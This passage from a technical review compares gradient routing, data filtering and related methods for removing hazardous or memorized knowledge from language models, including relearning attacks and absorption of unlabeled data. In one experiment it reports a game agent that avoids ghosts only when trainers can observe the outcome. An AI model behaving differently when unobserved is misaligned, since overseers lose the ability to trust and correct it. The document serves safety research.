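The ratios behind these averages differ widely between domains. With only the virology module on, the GRAM model had a ratio of 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. The model with LoRA adapters, whose frozen part had never trained on any of the four domains, had 0.10, 0.60 and 0.72. Training on web pages and ordinary code evidently gives a model most of what it needs to predict papers on computer security. Cleaner separation between modules would not solve this, because the same skill remains even when those papers are filtered out of the training data.

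GRAM's advantage over filtering on the kept domains (0.97 against 0.82) needs a more cautious interpretation. Roland and colleagues attribute it to the other three domains, which a filtered model never trains on and which may teach something useful about the one it keeps. At least two other explanations are possible. GRAM trained on the domain text three or four times as often, and both GRAM and the filtered models may have used batches mixed differently from those of the ordinary model used as the baseline.

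This second reason arises because a graphics processor can't hold a large batch at once, so the software runs several small ones, adds up their gradients and then takes one step. Small batches with different labels therefore cause the same difficulty for parameter masking as a single mixed batch. Roland and colleagues later solved this by running the frozen modules on detached copies of their parameters.

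The ordinary model mixed labels within each training step at every size, while the other methods did so only at 5 billion parameters. At 200 million parameters, an ordinary model trained without mixing had a ratio of 0.76 on the four domains, although it had read all of them. The filtered models' ratio of 0.82 may therefore be partly due to training without mixing. Mixing had a negligible effect on removal in the GRAM model, whose ratio on removed domains was 0.70 without mixing and 0.69 with it.

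A module can be left partly on by multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1. As the team raised this number, the ratio on the module's domain rose steadily from the ablated level to about 1, while the ratio on general text stayed flat. In a few example sentences, ablation raised the loss on technical terms such as "fission" and left the loss on ordinary words nearly unchanged.

### Larger models

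Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter and kept the combined text of the four domains at 1% of the general text. In the table, every model keeps virology, and the ratios are averages over the other three domains.

| Parameters | Tokens of general text | Filtering, removed | GRAM, removed | Filtering, after relearning | GRAM, after relearning |
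|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 1 billion | 0.67 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 200 million | 4 billion | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 800 million | 16 billion | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 5 billion | 99 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

GRAM stayed close to filtering throughout, and so did LoRA. In the relearning columns, a 50-million-parameter model recovered everything and a 5-billion-parameter model almost nothing, but much of that improvement comes from the design of the test. The attacker always had half a million tokens per domain, about a fifth of what the smallest model's training set held on each subject and about 0.2% of what the largest one's held. Roland and colleagues expected the gap for this reason. An attacker whose supply of text grew with the model would presumably do better.

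A compute ratio also compares each model only with an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues point out that the larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. The ablated 5-billion-parameter model predicts them about as well as an ordinary model of that size does after 42% of a training run of about 100 billion tokens. The smallest model in the series, even with nothing removed, was trained on only about 1 billion tokens. Whether a model can help someone build a weapon depends on its absolute ability, so a falling ratio doesn't show that larger models with ablated modules are safer than small ones.

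The 5-billion-parameter GRAM model was an outlier in the series, with a ratio of 1.51 on virology, which it was supposed to keep, compared with 1.01 for filtering. This was the first size at which GRAM mixed labels within each step. At smaller sizes, the team had oversampled the domain text to compensate for unmixed batches. They kept the oversampling at this size and consider the result an artifact of that setting. They now think GRAM with mixed batches needs no oversampling.

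### Sixteen versions of one model

Four modules that can each be on or off give $2^4 = 16$ versions of the model from one training run, while filtering would need sixteen runs. With fully labeled data, however, at most one module is on at a time during training, so the network is never trained with all four on.

This version worked fairly well in the 800-million-parameter model. The table shows compute ratios with only the virology part on and with all four parts on.

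| Text | GRAM, virology on | GRAM, all on | LoRA, virology on | LoRA, all on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Virology | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Nuclear physics | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Lisp | 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.84 |

GRAM lost a little on general text and virology but was good at all four domains. The LoRA model lost about a fifth of its ratio on general text and on virology, and its cybersecurity adapter hardly helped.

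Roland and colleagues don't yet have a clear explanation, but the training procedure suggests one. Each LoRA adapter learns to correct a frozen network with no other adapter present. When four adapters are on, each block receives four separately trained corrections, and the later blocks get inputs unlike those in training. GRAM's modules also train separately from one another, but the general parameters keep training alongside them, and turning on random modules during training on general text teaches the network to tolerate extra activity.

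An experiment at 100 million parameters supports an explanation based on training. The team swapped the parts, building GRAM with LoRA adapters and the fine-tuned version with extra neurons. The results depended on how the parts were trained and hardly at all on whether they were adapters or neurons. This experiment didn't test combinations, though, and the published results cover only the six of sixteen versions that have no parts on, one part on, or all four on.

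If the labels are complete and customers need only one domain at a time, LoRA on a filtered model does about as well as GRAM and is probably simpler to build. GRAM does better when a customer needs several domains, and its advantage is larger when half the labels are missing.

### Neurons that catch memorized text

Giving each domain its own module is practical for a handful of domains. Removing one news article or one person's biography requires a much finer division, and a model can't have a separate module for each of several million documents. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the company DatologyAI approached this problem through research on memorization, the tendency of language models to learn repeated passages word for word.

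Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, first tried strict gradient masking. They trained a small model on 20,000 children's stories that appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times. In each MLP, training on the repeated stories updated only the memorization neurons, and training on the other stories updated only the general neurons. The model learned more slowly than an ordinary one and ended with a clearly higher loss on new stories. Deleting the memorization neurons raised that loss further, and the increase grew as training went on.

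They give two reasons. The general neurons learned nothing from the repeated stories, which made up about 39% of training sequences. The memorization neurons were also active in every forward pass, so the general neurons adapted to their presence. These are fair criticisms of that scheme, but they apply less to gradient routing in general. Hazardous text would be a much smaller share of the training data, and both SGTM and GRAM often run general text with the reserved parameters switched off to keep the rest of the model from depending on them.

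Ghosal and colleagues then replaced the gradient masks with a weaker constraint. Seventy percent of the MLP neurons are active on all text. The other 30% form a pool of memorization sinks. Each story has an identifier that selects the same 30% of that pool every time the story appears, and the remaining sinks are off. The shared neurons can learn from all the text, so only the course of training can keep them from memorizing a story.

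The argument is that the shared neurons retain general skill better than the exact wording of any one story. Grammar and common facts recur in every story, so each training step reinforces them in the shared neurons. Training reinforces a story's exact wording only when that story appears, and the steps in between partly overwrite it. The story's sinks are off for most other stories, so fewer steps overwrite what they store. They retain the wording, which lowers the loss on that story and leaves little further signal for the shared neurons to learn it.

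In the small model, the sinks held much of the memorized text but not all of it. An ordinary model had a loss near zero on the repeated stories. The model with its sinks removed had a loss on those stories about 66% as high as a model that had not memorized them. Its loss on new stories matched that of an ordinary model. In models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. The method still worked when up to 10% of the repetitions had wrong identifiers, but it worked much less well at 50%. Ghosal and colleagues left attempts to extract the remaining text for later work.

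### A mask for each of six million articles

The sinks in that design only stored memorized text, with no way to single out one document's share. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) adds a way to do this. In its models, called NULLs, the developer divides the training text into sources, such as single documents or groups of documents on one topic. Each source's name seeds a random number generator, which picks the sinks for that source. This requires one changed line of code, which multiplies the MLP neurons by the source's mask.

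In their largest experiment, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia for seven passes, about 32 billion tokens, treating each of the roughly 6 million articles as a separate source. Each MLP had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 sinks, of which 100 were active for each article. On average, two articles therefore share only one or two of their 100 sinks in each layer, but each sink is active for about 75,000 articles.

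Removing an article means no longer using its mask. When the model runs, it compares the prompt with a stored summary vector for each article and switches on the mask of the article whose vector is closest. To simulate a removed article, Ghosal and colleagues used the mask of the next closest article instead.

They wrote fill-in-the-blank questions from sentences in the articles and scored the answers with a truth ratio:

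$$\text{TR} = \frac{P(\text{correct answer})^{1/n}}{\text{average of } P(\text{wrong answer})^{1/n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in each answer, so long answers are not at a disadvantage. If the model gives the correct answer a typical probability of 0.3 per token and the plausible wrong answers average 0.1, the ratio is 3. Ghosal and colleagues count a fact as remembered if the ratio is above 1.

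They also trained a model without the target articles so they could separate three kinds of facts. Shared facts appear in several articles. Unique facts appear in only one, and the model trained without that article gets them wrong. Inferred facts also appear in only one, but that model can work them out from related text. Switching off an article's mask sharply reduced the truth ratio on unique facts and left shared and inferred facts almost unchanged, as did training without the article. Two post-hoc unlearning methods, gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO), damaged related facts about as fast as the targeted ones.

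Facts shared between articles survive the removal of one article for the same reason that grammar survives the removal of memorization sinks. Every article that mentions a fact reinforces it in the shared neurons, so nobody has to mark which facts are shared. This suits a publisher who wants one article withdrawn, but not a developer who wants to remove virology, because facts that recur across thousands of virology papers would be stored in the shared neurons. The developer would have to define the whole subject as one source. Roland and colleagues point out that GRAM, unlike NULLs, restricts what the shared parameters learn from forget data, which they think may matter for isolating a broad subject.

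### Harry Potter as a single source

Ghosal and colleagues did test a larger source. They trained another 1-billion-parameter model on 3.8 billion tokens of web pages and the seven Harry Potter books. They grouped the web pages into 5,000 clusters by topic and treated the books as one more cluster. With the books' mask off, the model's loss on the books and its truth ratio on 200 questions matched those of a model trained only on the web pages.

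Given the first words of the series, the model wrote about Hogwarts and Madame Maxime with the mask on, and about a city council with the mask off. With the mask off, an automated search for prompts that would make the model reproduce the books did no better than it did on a model that had never read them. When fine-tuned on part of the books, both models also learned the rest at about the same pace, whereas ten steps of fine-tuning undid NPO on an ordinary model.

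These attacks left the mask off, but its neurons are still in the model. Anyone who has the weights and the code can generate the mask from the source's name and switch it back on. A company can prevent this if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if it releases the model openly. Ghosal and colleagues mention a permanent alternative, setting the weights of the source's sinks to zero, but report no experiment with it. With the Wikipedia settings, this would quickly damage the model, because each deletion removes 1.25% of the pool in every layer. About 55 deletions would remove half of the pool, including about half of each remaining article's sinks.

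A NULLs model averaged 56.0% accuracy on four multiple-choice benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model. This is weak evidence that their general abilities are similar, since both models scored only slightly above chance on one of the four, Winogrande, where each question has two options.

### Instruction tuning, production and re-derived knowledge

All these results come from models that have only been pretrained. Before release, developers also fine-tune a model to follow instructions and often train it further on human ratings of its answers. Roland and colleagues don't know whether this would strengthen or weaken the separation between modules. Fine-tuning usually updates the whole network, so example answers about biology could put some of the removed knowledge back into the general parameters. Ghosal and colleagues leave the same question open for NULLs and suggest adding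 a penalty to keep each source's knowledge in place.

Nobody has reported using either method in production. Anthropic isn't sure it will ever apply GRAM to its Claude models. Roland and colleagues have not tested GRAM at the scale of the leading models, and they warn that building it into a production system would take significant effort and add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid.

A reader of the LessWrong post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues raised the more basic objection that GRAM may stop being useful once models can learn continually and re-derive whatever knowledge they lack. The reply in the thread was that data filtering faces the same problem and that both remain worthwhile. If a user gives a closed model large amounts of virology to read, its developer can monitor that text and intervene before the model produces dangerous instructions. Working through millions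 of tokens for each request also takes the model far more computation than if it already knew the subject.

The reply applies only to knowledge supplied in the prompt. Nobody monitors the prompts of an open model that runs on the attacker's own computer. Reading through the literature also gets easier as hardware improves and models handle longer texts. A model that could work out the missing steps from general biology would need no virology text at all, and GRAM deliberately leaves general biology intact. We can't tell from the published experiments how soon this might matter, because they measure how well small models predict text, not what a model that reasons well could reconstruct.

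## Absorption: why unlabeled data follows labeled data

In any large training set, some of the forget data has no label. This text trains the whole network under both data filtering and gradient routing. Data filtering does nothing to remove what the network learns from it. In several gradient routing experiments, however, much of what the network learned from such text ended up in the reserved parameters, and ablating them removed it. Cloud and colleagues named this effect absorption and proposed an explanation for it.

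Under the absorption hypothesis, routing the labeled forget data makes the reserved parameters develop features that help predict it, such as neurons that respond to virology. Features usually help with more than the text that produced them, so when the network processes an unlabeled virology paper, the same neurons respond and improve the prediction. This reduces the error on that paper, and therefore its gradient, so the general parameters have little left to learn from it.

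The effect may also reinforce itself, because training on the unlabeled paper updates the reserved parameters too and so improves the features that helped predict it.

The hypothesis requires the reserved parameters to be active in the forward pass on unlabeled text, since an inactive neuron can't reduce the error. It also requires them to learn the relevant features before the general parameters do.

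### A toy model

A model with two numbers shows how this could work. It is only an illustration, and real networks differ from it in ways that matter. Let $r$ be what the general parameters contribute to a prediction about forget data and $f$ what the reserved parameters contribute. The prediction is $r + f$, the target is 1, and both numbers start at 0. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for each number is minus the remaining gap:

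$$g = 1 - r - f$$

A labeled example raises only $f$, by the learning rate times $g$. An unlabeled example raises both $r$ and $f$ by that amount. Suppose that a share $p$ of the forget examples has labels and that the two kinds are thoroughly mixed. Then $f$ grows on every example but $r$ grows only on a share $1-p$ of them, so $r$ is always $1-p$ times as large as $f$. Learning stops when the two add up to 1, which gives

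$$r = \frac{1-p}{2-p}$$

If half the examples have labels, $r$ ends at 1/3 and $f$ at 2/3. Ablation removes $f$, so the model keeps a third of what it learned. Data filtering drops the labeled half and reserves no parameters. The unlabeled half then pushes $r$ to 1, though more slowly, because $r$ is the only parameter learning the target.

Not all of this gain comes from routing. With no labels, the formula gives 1/2, because the two parts contribute equally and ablation removes one of them. In real models, reserved parameters are a small minority, 1.7% in the Wikipedia model that Shilov and colleagues trained. If the prediction is a sum of ten general weights and one reserved weight, the general weights together end at 0.91 without labels and at 0.83 when half the examples are labeled. If real networks behaved like this, absorption would be weak.

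The order of the examples makes a large difference. If all the labeled examples come first and there are enough of them, $f$ reaches 1 and the gap closes, so the unlabeled examples don't change $r$. If the labeled examples only bring $f$ to 0.9, the unlabeled ones split the remaining 0.1 equally and $r$ ends at 0.05. If the unlabeled examples come first, $r$ and $f$ both reach 1/2, and the labeled examples have no effect. The general parameters keep what they have learned because a zero mask prevents learning but doesn't undo it.

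In the toy model every example teaches the same thing, so once the network has learned it, no error remains on any example. A real unlabeled virology paper also contains facts that appear in no labeled paper. Features in the reserved parameters can make such a fact easier to learn there, but the prediction still has an error until some part of the network learns it.

### Why a small lead can grow

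A neuron's contribution depends on the product of its input and output weights, which the toy model can imitate with $f = ab$ and $r = cd$. The gradient of $a$ is then proportional to $gb$, and that of $b$ to $ga$. If $a = b$, one small step raises $f$ by about $2\eta g f$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Likewise, if $c = d$, a step on an unlabeled example raises $r$ by about $2\eta g r$. Each path grows in proportion to its current size, so the larger path learns faster from the same example.

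Suppose labeled examples have raised $f$ to 0.5 while $r$ is still at 0.01, and all later examples are unlabeled. Each one raises $f$ 50 times as much as $r$, so their ratio stays at 50 to 1 until the gap closes, and $r$ ends at 1/51, or about 0.02. With single weights, $f$ and $r$ would have split the remaining gap almost equally, leaving $r$ at about 0.25.

When labeled and unlabeled examples are mixed, the growth rates lead to

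$$\frac{r}{r_0} = \left(\frac{f}{f_0}\right)^{1-p}$$

where $r_0$ and $f_0$ are the starting values. The table gives the final value of $r$, which is what survives ablation. Both two-layer paths start at 0.01.

| Share of forget data with labels | Single weights | Two-layer paths | Data filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.44 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.02 | 1 |

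The advantage depends on both paths starting small. If they start at 0.1, they have less growing to do, and $r$ ends at 0.27 instead of 0.10 when half the examples are labeled. The size of the reserved part also matters. With ten general paths for each reserved path, all starting at 0.01, the general paths together end at 0.62.

The optimizer, Adam, weakens the effect further because it divides each gradient by its typical size. A larger path still grows faster, but only roughly in proportion to the square root of its size. In the example with 0.5 and 0.01, the reserved path would grow about 7 times as fast instead of 50 times.

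The toy model shows that absorption is possible under ordinary training rules and that an early lead favours it. It can't predict how strong absorption is in a transformer, because its results depend on starting values, relative sizes and the order of the data, and its two paths learn exactly the same thing.

### One word and its neighbours

The clearest example of features spreading beyond their labels comes from an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues routed a single word. They trained a 20-layer model with 303 million parameters on about 5.9 billion tokens of educational web pages. Wherever the next token was " California" (with a leading space), they masked the gradient in every entry of the residual stream except the first, after layers 6 to 18. For those predictions, earlier layers could learn only through that one entry. They trained on all other tokens as usual.

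To find out what the entry had come to represent, they looked at the last step of the model. Each token in the vocabulary has an output vector, and the model computes the token's score by multiplying this vector with the final residual stream entry by entry and adding up the products. If $U_i$ is the output vector of token $i$ and $U_{i,0}$ its first entry, the ratio

$$\frac{U_{i,0}}{\lVert U_i \rVert}$$

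measures how closely the vector lines up with the routed entry. The team ranked all tokens by this ratio. The California feature happened to have a negative sign, so they took the most negative values.

"California" came first, followed by two of its variants and then "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas", "Florida", "Arizona" and "Sacramento". Other American states and Californian places filled much of the next hundred positions, and the first 300 tokens also included "Schwarzenegger", "Yosemite" and "almonds". The team had routed none of these words. The list also contains tokens with no visible connection to California, such as "timeout", "parsed" and "villain", and the connection weakens further down.

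The entry also affected what the model wrote. Cloud and colleagues generated five samples of 150 tokens from an empty prompt, then five more while subtracting 30 from the entry after layer 10. Four of the five altered samples discussed California, including its wine, farms and school funding, while none of the ordinary samples mentioned it. The fifth altered sample was about the vagus nerve. The text was often incoherent. For example, one sample called California's wine business the third largest industry in Florida.

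Single entries of the residual stream usually have no recognizable meaning, so the routing almost certainly caused this one to represent California. The experiment supports the claim that a routed feature is also used for related words, but it doesn't show that the rest of the network learned less about those words. Cloud and colleagues did not set the entry to zero and measure the loss on text about Oregon, and the ranking shows which tokens line up best with the entry but not how strongly they depend on it.

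The ranking could also have a simpler explanation. In language models, words with similar uses tend to have similar output vectors. If routing gave "California" a large component along one entry, "Oregon" might acquire one because its vector is similar, while most of the model's information about Oregon remained in other entries. The larger virology model is better evidence that removal spreads beyond the routed words, since its loss also rose on biology text with the 20 routed tokens left out.

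### Gradients in a bilingual model

Shilov and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly by measuring which parameters the gradient from unlabeled text would go to. They used SGTM to train a 64-million-parameter model on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and Spanish. Spanish was the forget data, and each block reserved one of its 32 attention heads and 64 of its 2,048 MLP neurons for it. For this measurement, every Spanish story had a label, a quarter of the English stories had a retain label, and the rest of the English stories were unlabeled.

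After training, they ran test stories in both languages through the network without any masks, as if all of them were unlabeled. For each story they computed the gradient for the reserved and the general parameters separately. The general parameters are far more numerous, so the raw sizes are hard to compare. The team therefore used the relative gradient norm,

$$\frac{\lvert \nabla_\theta L \rvert}{\lvert \theta \rvert}$$

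which divides the length of the gradient by the length of the parameter vector it applies to. A larger value means that the story would change these parameters more in proportion to their size.

Relative gradients were larger in the reserved parameters for Spanish stories and in the general parameters for English stories. The reserved parameters also received much stronger gradients from Spanish than from English. Unlabeled English stories had trained the reserved parameters throughout, so this difference isn't simply due to a lack of training on English.

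The separation was much weaker in the general parameters, where relative gradients were only slightly larger for English than for Spanish. If gradient size were all that mattered, unlabeled Spanish would change these parameters almost as much as English does. But in the same bilingual setup, leaving up to 20% of the Spanish unlabeled had hardly reduced the model's forgetting. Shilov and colleagues infer that gradient size doesn't fully describe what the model learns from an update, and that gradient direction probably plays a crucial role. They leave the geometry of the updates to future work.

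Direction could matter in several ways. Gradients from different Spanish stories might point in different directions in the general parameters and partly cancel, but add up in the reserved parameters. Spanish stories might also adjust features that both languages use, such as those that track who is speaking, which would improve the general parameters without adding knowledge of Spanish to them. The published measurements can't distinguish between these possibilities.

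Shilov and colleagues consider the results empirical evidence for absorption and even say that the mechanism emerges in practice. The measurement supports one part of the hypothesis, that trained reserved parameters receive strong gradients from forget text without any mask. Because of its design, it is weaker evidence for the rest.

One reason is that the team measured a finished model that had never trained on unlabeled Spanish. Absorption has to work from the beginning of training, when the reserved parameters have learned little and the general ones could still learn Spanish first. Gradients measured at the end show which parameters a new Spanish story would update once the separation exists, but not how the separation survives when some of the Spanish is unlabeled from the first step.

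The normalization also complicates the comparison. Most general parameters in this model are used for English, and many of their neurons may barely respond to a Spanish story. Dividing by the norm of the whole parameter vector then makes the gradient look small, even if the neurons that do respond receive a strong one. The relative norm also doesn't capture the advantage in the two-layer toy model. There, the larger path has a larger absolute gradient, but the gradient divided by the size of the path's own weights is exactly $g$ for both paths. The measured separation must therefore have another source, most likely that the reserved neurons respond specifically to Spanish.

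The measurement also did not include the error on unlabeled Spanish, which the reserved parameters should reduce under the hypothesis. A direct check would be to compute the general parameters' gradients on Spanish with the reserved parameters switched on and then off. If absorption works as proposed, the gradients should be clearly smaller with them on.

### DEMix: no shared forward pass, no absorption

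DEMix, the modular design used as a baseline for ERA, runs only one expert MLP per layer on each document. In *DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021), each source of text, such as medical papers, court opinions or Reddit, has its own expert in every layer, and all sources share the attention layers and embeddings.

This works well for removal when every document has the right label. Gururangan and colleagues trained a model on eight sources, then switched off one expert at a time and measured perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so higher is worse) on the corresponding source. Perplexity rose from 18.2 to 28.5 on average, close to the 30.6 of models trained without that source. For web text and news, switching off the expert led to higher perplexity than leaving the source out of training. They conjecture that most source-specific learning happens in the experts, but warn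 that the common parameters learn from all the data, so switching off an expert can't guarantee that the model has forgotten that expert's source.

Cloud and colleagues adapted the design to their story model, with one expert for retain stories and another for labeled forget stories in every layer. Unlabeled forget stories went to the retain expert. With complete labels, ablating the forget expert raised the loss on forget stories. At every proportion of missing labels they tested, ablating it lowered that loss, because the retain expert predicted those stories better than the forget expert did.

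The toy model shows why DEMix can't absorb unlabeled data. The prediction for an unlabeled example is $r$ alone, so the gap is $1 - r$ however large $f$ is. The unlabeled examples therefore push $r$ to 1, as they do with data filtering. A feature in one expert can't prevent another expert from learning the same feature, because the second expert never has access to the first expert's copy.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the forward pass, though, because DEMix differs from ERA in other ways too. Its forget expert learns only from labeled forget stories, at most a fifth of the training set, while ERA's reserved neurons learn from all the stories. Cloud and colleagues note that separating the experts leaves each with less data and prevents generalization between them. That alone could make the forget expert worse than the retain expert, so the result is consistent with the absorption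 hypothesis but isn't a strong test of it.

The same reasoning applies to newer modular schemes. When Roland and colleagues train on fully labeled data, they run each module on only a small share of the general text. If that text included a virology paper by mistake, the general parameters would usually have to learn it with the virology module off. A developer who expects missing labels would need to run the modules on text that might be mislabeled, as SGTM does with its unlabeled data.

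### Other explanations

The negative multipliers in ERA could produce some of what looks like absorption. On a labeled story, the mask reverses the signal to the original neurons for words such as "tree", so labeled stories may cancel what those neurons learn from unlabeled ones. In the toy model with single weights, if a labeled example lowers $r$ by 0.75 times as much as it raises $f$, and half the examples are labeled, $r$ ends at 0.11 instead of 0.33. When more than about 57% are labeled, $r$ becomes negative, so the general part works against the right answer.

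Such cancellation could make ERA robust to missing labels even if the reserved neurons did nothing to reduce the error on unlabeled stories. It can't explain SGTM's results, because SGTM uses only zeros as masks and still shows little leakage from unlabeled Spanish.

Alternatively, the general parameters may learn from unlabeled forget data, but in a form that depends on the reserved ones. A general neuron might learn to refine a signal that a reserved neuron provides. Ablation would then remove the signal and raise the forget loss, although part of the knowledge would remain, and fine-tuning should lower the loss quickly. In the Wikipedia experiment, the SGTM model's biology loss fell faster at first than that of an equally weak model trained on weakly filtered data, and the two curves converged only in the later stages of fine-tuning. Dependence may therefore explain some of the effect,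 but the slow recovery afterward suggests that much of the knowledge was really missing.

Shilov and colleagues found less leakage in larger models, even though they kept the reserved part the same size. This doesn't fit the simple toy model, which predicts weaker absorption as the general part grows. Larger models may form more specialized features, so that Spanish and English share fewer neurons. But the larger models also trained on more text, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of model size from the effect of more training text.

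Cloud and colleagues trained a small game-playing agent whose behavior suggests that separation, once established, may not last. The agent moves on a 25-square grid and earns a reward for reaching either a diamond or a ghost. Its network has one expert module for each goal and a gating network that sets each expert's weight. When the trainers could see which goal the agent had reached, the update trained only the matching expert, and an extra loss term trained the gate to favor that expert. Other episodes trained the whole network normally.

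The team also trained a version in which both experts always had equal weight, as $r$ and $f$ do in the toy model. Early in training the experts specialized somewhat, but on average the specialization later faded. A learned gate without routing did not produce reliable specialization either. Specialization was stable only when the learned gate and routing were combined. In the toy model a lead never shrinks, because learning stops once the gap closes. Reinforcement learning keeps producing noisy updates, which may gradually mix the experts again. The agent is too different from a language model to show that the same would happen in pretraining. A run much longer than the published ones could test whether absorption weakens as unlabeled text continues to train all the parameters.

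## Missing and mistaken labels at random

A labeler can miss hazardous text or flag harmless text as hazardous. Absorption helps only with missed text, so the case for gradient routing over data filtering depends on how often each mistake happens and how much harm it does.

A classifier usually gives each document a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a document counts as hazardous. A lower threshold catches more hazardous text but also flags more harmless text. Because hazardous text is rare, even an accurate classifier flags a lot of harmless text. Suppose 1 document in 100 is hazardous, and a classifier catches 98% of the hazardous documents and flags 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 documents, it flags 980 hazardous and 990 harmless ones, and it misses 20 hazardous ones.

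| Mistake | Data filtering | Gradient routing |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous text missed | Trains parameters that all stay in the model | Trains the whole network, but the reserved parameters may absorb much of it |
| Harmless text flagged | The model never reads it | Trains mainly the reserved parameters, so ablation removes most of what it taught |

Gradient routing has little advantage over filtering when the labeler flags harmless text. Filtering can replace that text with other text, while routing uses computation to train on it and then deletes most of what the model learned from it. The model keeps that knowledge until ablation, which matters if the developer also offers the full model to trusted users.

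To measure the effect of labeling mistakes, researchers start with data whose true labels they know and change some of the labels at random. The missed documents are then a random sample of the forget data, so they closely resemble the labeled ones, which is the easiest case for absorption.

### Forest stories without labels

Cloud and colleagues trained their 28-million-parameter story model with different shares of the forest stories labeled, at least five times for each share. They treated unlabeled forest stories as retain stories, both in training and when they applied RMU afterward. Test stories always had the right labels.

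They measured how much each method raised the forget loss, both immediately and after retraining on 64 forest stories. Whenever some labels were missing, ERA raised it more than filtering did on both measures. Some of this advantage may come from ERA's negative multipliers, which let labeled stories undo part of what the original neurons learn from unlabeled ones.

ERA's retain loss rose in proportion to the amount of data it routed, so the loss was highest when labels were complete, which was also when ERA had no advantage over filtering.

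With complete labels, the ERA model also had a higher forget loss after retraining than the RMU model. However, the ERA model was worse than an ordinary model on forest stories even before ablation. Measured by the rise in loss from that starting point, ERA resisted retraining about as well as RMU. The comparisons with missing labels already correct for this, so they are better evidence for ERA than its final loss with complete labels.

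### An agent whose trainers see few outcomes

Cloud and colleagues also removed labels at random in their experiment with the game-playing agent. The trainers wanted the agent to go to the diamond, not the ghost, but they could see which goal it reached only in a random share of cases. The agent could tell in advance which goals the trainers would see.

One agent trained on reward alone, receiving −1 for reaching a ghost that the trainers saw and +1 for reaching any other goal. It learned to avoid ghosts when the trainers could see them and to walk to nearby ghosts when they couldn't. A filtered agent trained only on episodes whose outcome the trainers saw, and it failed to learn no matter how long it trained.

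The routed agent learned from every episode, and the team then used only its diamond expert. This agent did better than the others even when the trainers saw only 1% of the outcomes. When they saw 5%, it performed about as well as the others did at 30%.

Another filtered agent trained on a random sample of episodes of the corresponding size, with every outcome visible, and eventually learned. The problem with ordinary filtering was therefore partly that it kept few episodes and partly that it kept only those that ended at a visible goal, which were not typical of the rest. Text filters usually keep unlabeled data, so the comparison applies to them only loosely, but it shows that discarding data can make what remains less representative as well as smaller.

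### Spanish among English stories

Shilov and colleagues used a language model to translate the entire English story collection into Spanish for their bilingual experiment. The Spanish version has 718 million tokens and the English version 466 million, because the tokenizer was designed mainly for English and splits Spanish words into more pieces. The forget data (Spanish) is therefore larger than the retain data (English), unlike in any realistic training set.

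They then left a chosen share of the Spanish stories unlabeled and trained 64-million-parameter models with SGTM, the earlier form of gradient routing that masks activations, or filtering. The filtered models were trained in one pass on everything except the labeled Spanish stories.

The filtered model's forget loss fell quickly when even a small part of the Spanish was unlabeled, since 1% of the Spanish is about 7 million tokens, enough to teach a small model a good deal of simple Spanish. Forget loss fell much more slowly for both forms of gradient routing. SGTM had the highest forget loss of the three methods at every unlabeled share above zero. Its retain loss was lower than that of the earlier form of routing but higher than that of filtering.

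With 1% of the Spanish unlabeled, SGTM's forget loss at the end of training was almost the same as a model's trained on English alone. Its English was weaker, though, at about the level the filtered model reached 80% of the way through training. To check whether this weakness explained the high forget loss, the team compared the models throughout training and found that SGTM had the higher forget loss at any given retain loss.

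The 80% figure probably understates SGTM's disadvantage. The learning rate falls toward the end of each run, and much of the final improvement comes in that phase. A filtered run planned to be 20% shorter would have gone through that phase too, and ended with a lower loss than the full-length run had reached at the same point. SGTM also processed about twice as many stories, because the filter skipped nearly all the Spanish. The extra processing would be negligible in a real training set, where hazardous material is a tiny fraction of the text.

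### Both mistakes at once

In another set of experiments with the bilingual setup, Shilov and colleagues independently varied the share of Spanish stories that the simulated labeler flagged and the share of English stories that it flagged by mistake. For each combination, they trained an SGTM model and a filtered model and calculated the difference between their losses. A tenth of the English stories always had a correct retain label, which assumes that a developer can identify at least some harmless text with certainty.

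When the labeler caught all the Spanish, filtering could match SGTM's forget loss. When it missed some, SGTM had the higher forget loss in most combinations, and its advantage was greatest when the labeler caught 40% to 80% of the Spanish. In that range, a lot of Spanish gets past the filter, but enough is labeled to concentrate what the model learns from it in the reserved parameters.

SGTM had a higher retain loss than filtering in most combinations. The gap was largest for accurate labelers and shrank as the labels got worse. One likely reason is that a poor labeler also raises the retain loss of the filtered model, which never reads the English stories that the labeler flags. Another is that SGTM trains more like an ordinary model when fewer stories have a forget label.

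The experiment somewhat disadvantages filtering because each filtered model trained on its remaining stories only once, so a model that lost English stories also trained for fewer steps. A developer would normally replace the removed stories with other text, as the team did in the Wikipedia experiment.

The results can also help a developer choose a classifier's threshold. Lowering it catches more forget data but wrongly flags more retain data, which traces a curve through the combinations that the team tested. Filtering needs a lower threshold than SGTM because the model learns fully from every missed document. With SGTM, the developer can flag less harmless text and rely on absorption for part of the missed text.

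### Leakage

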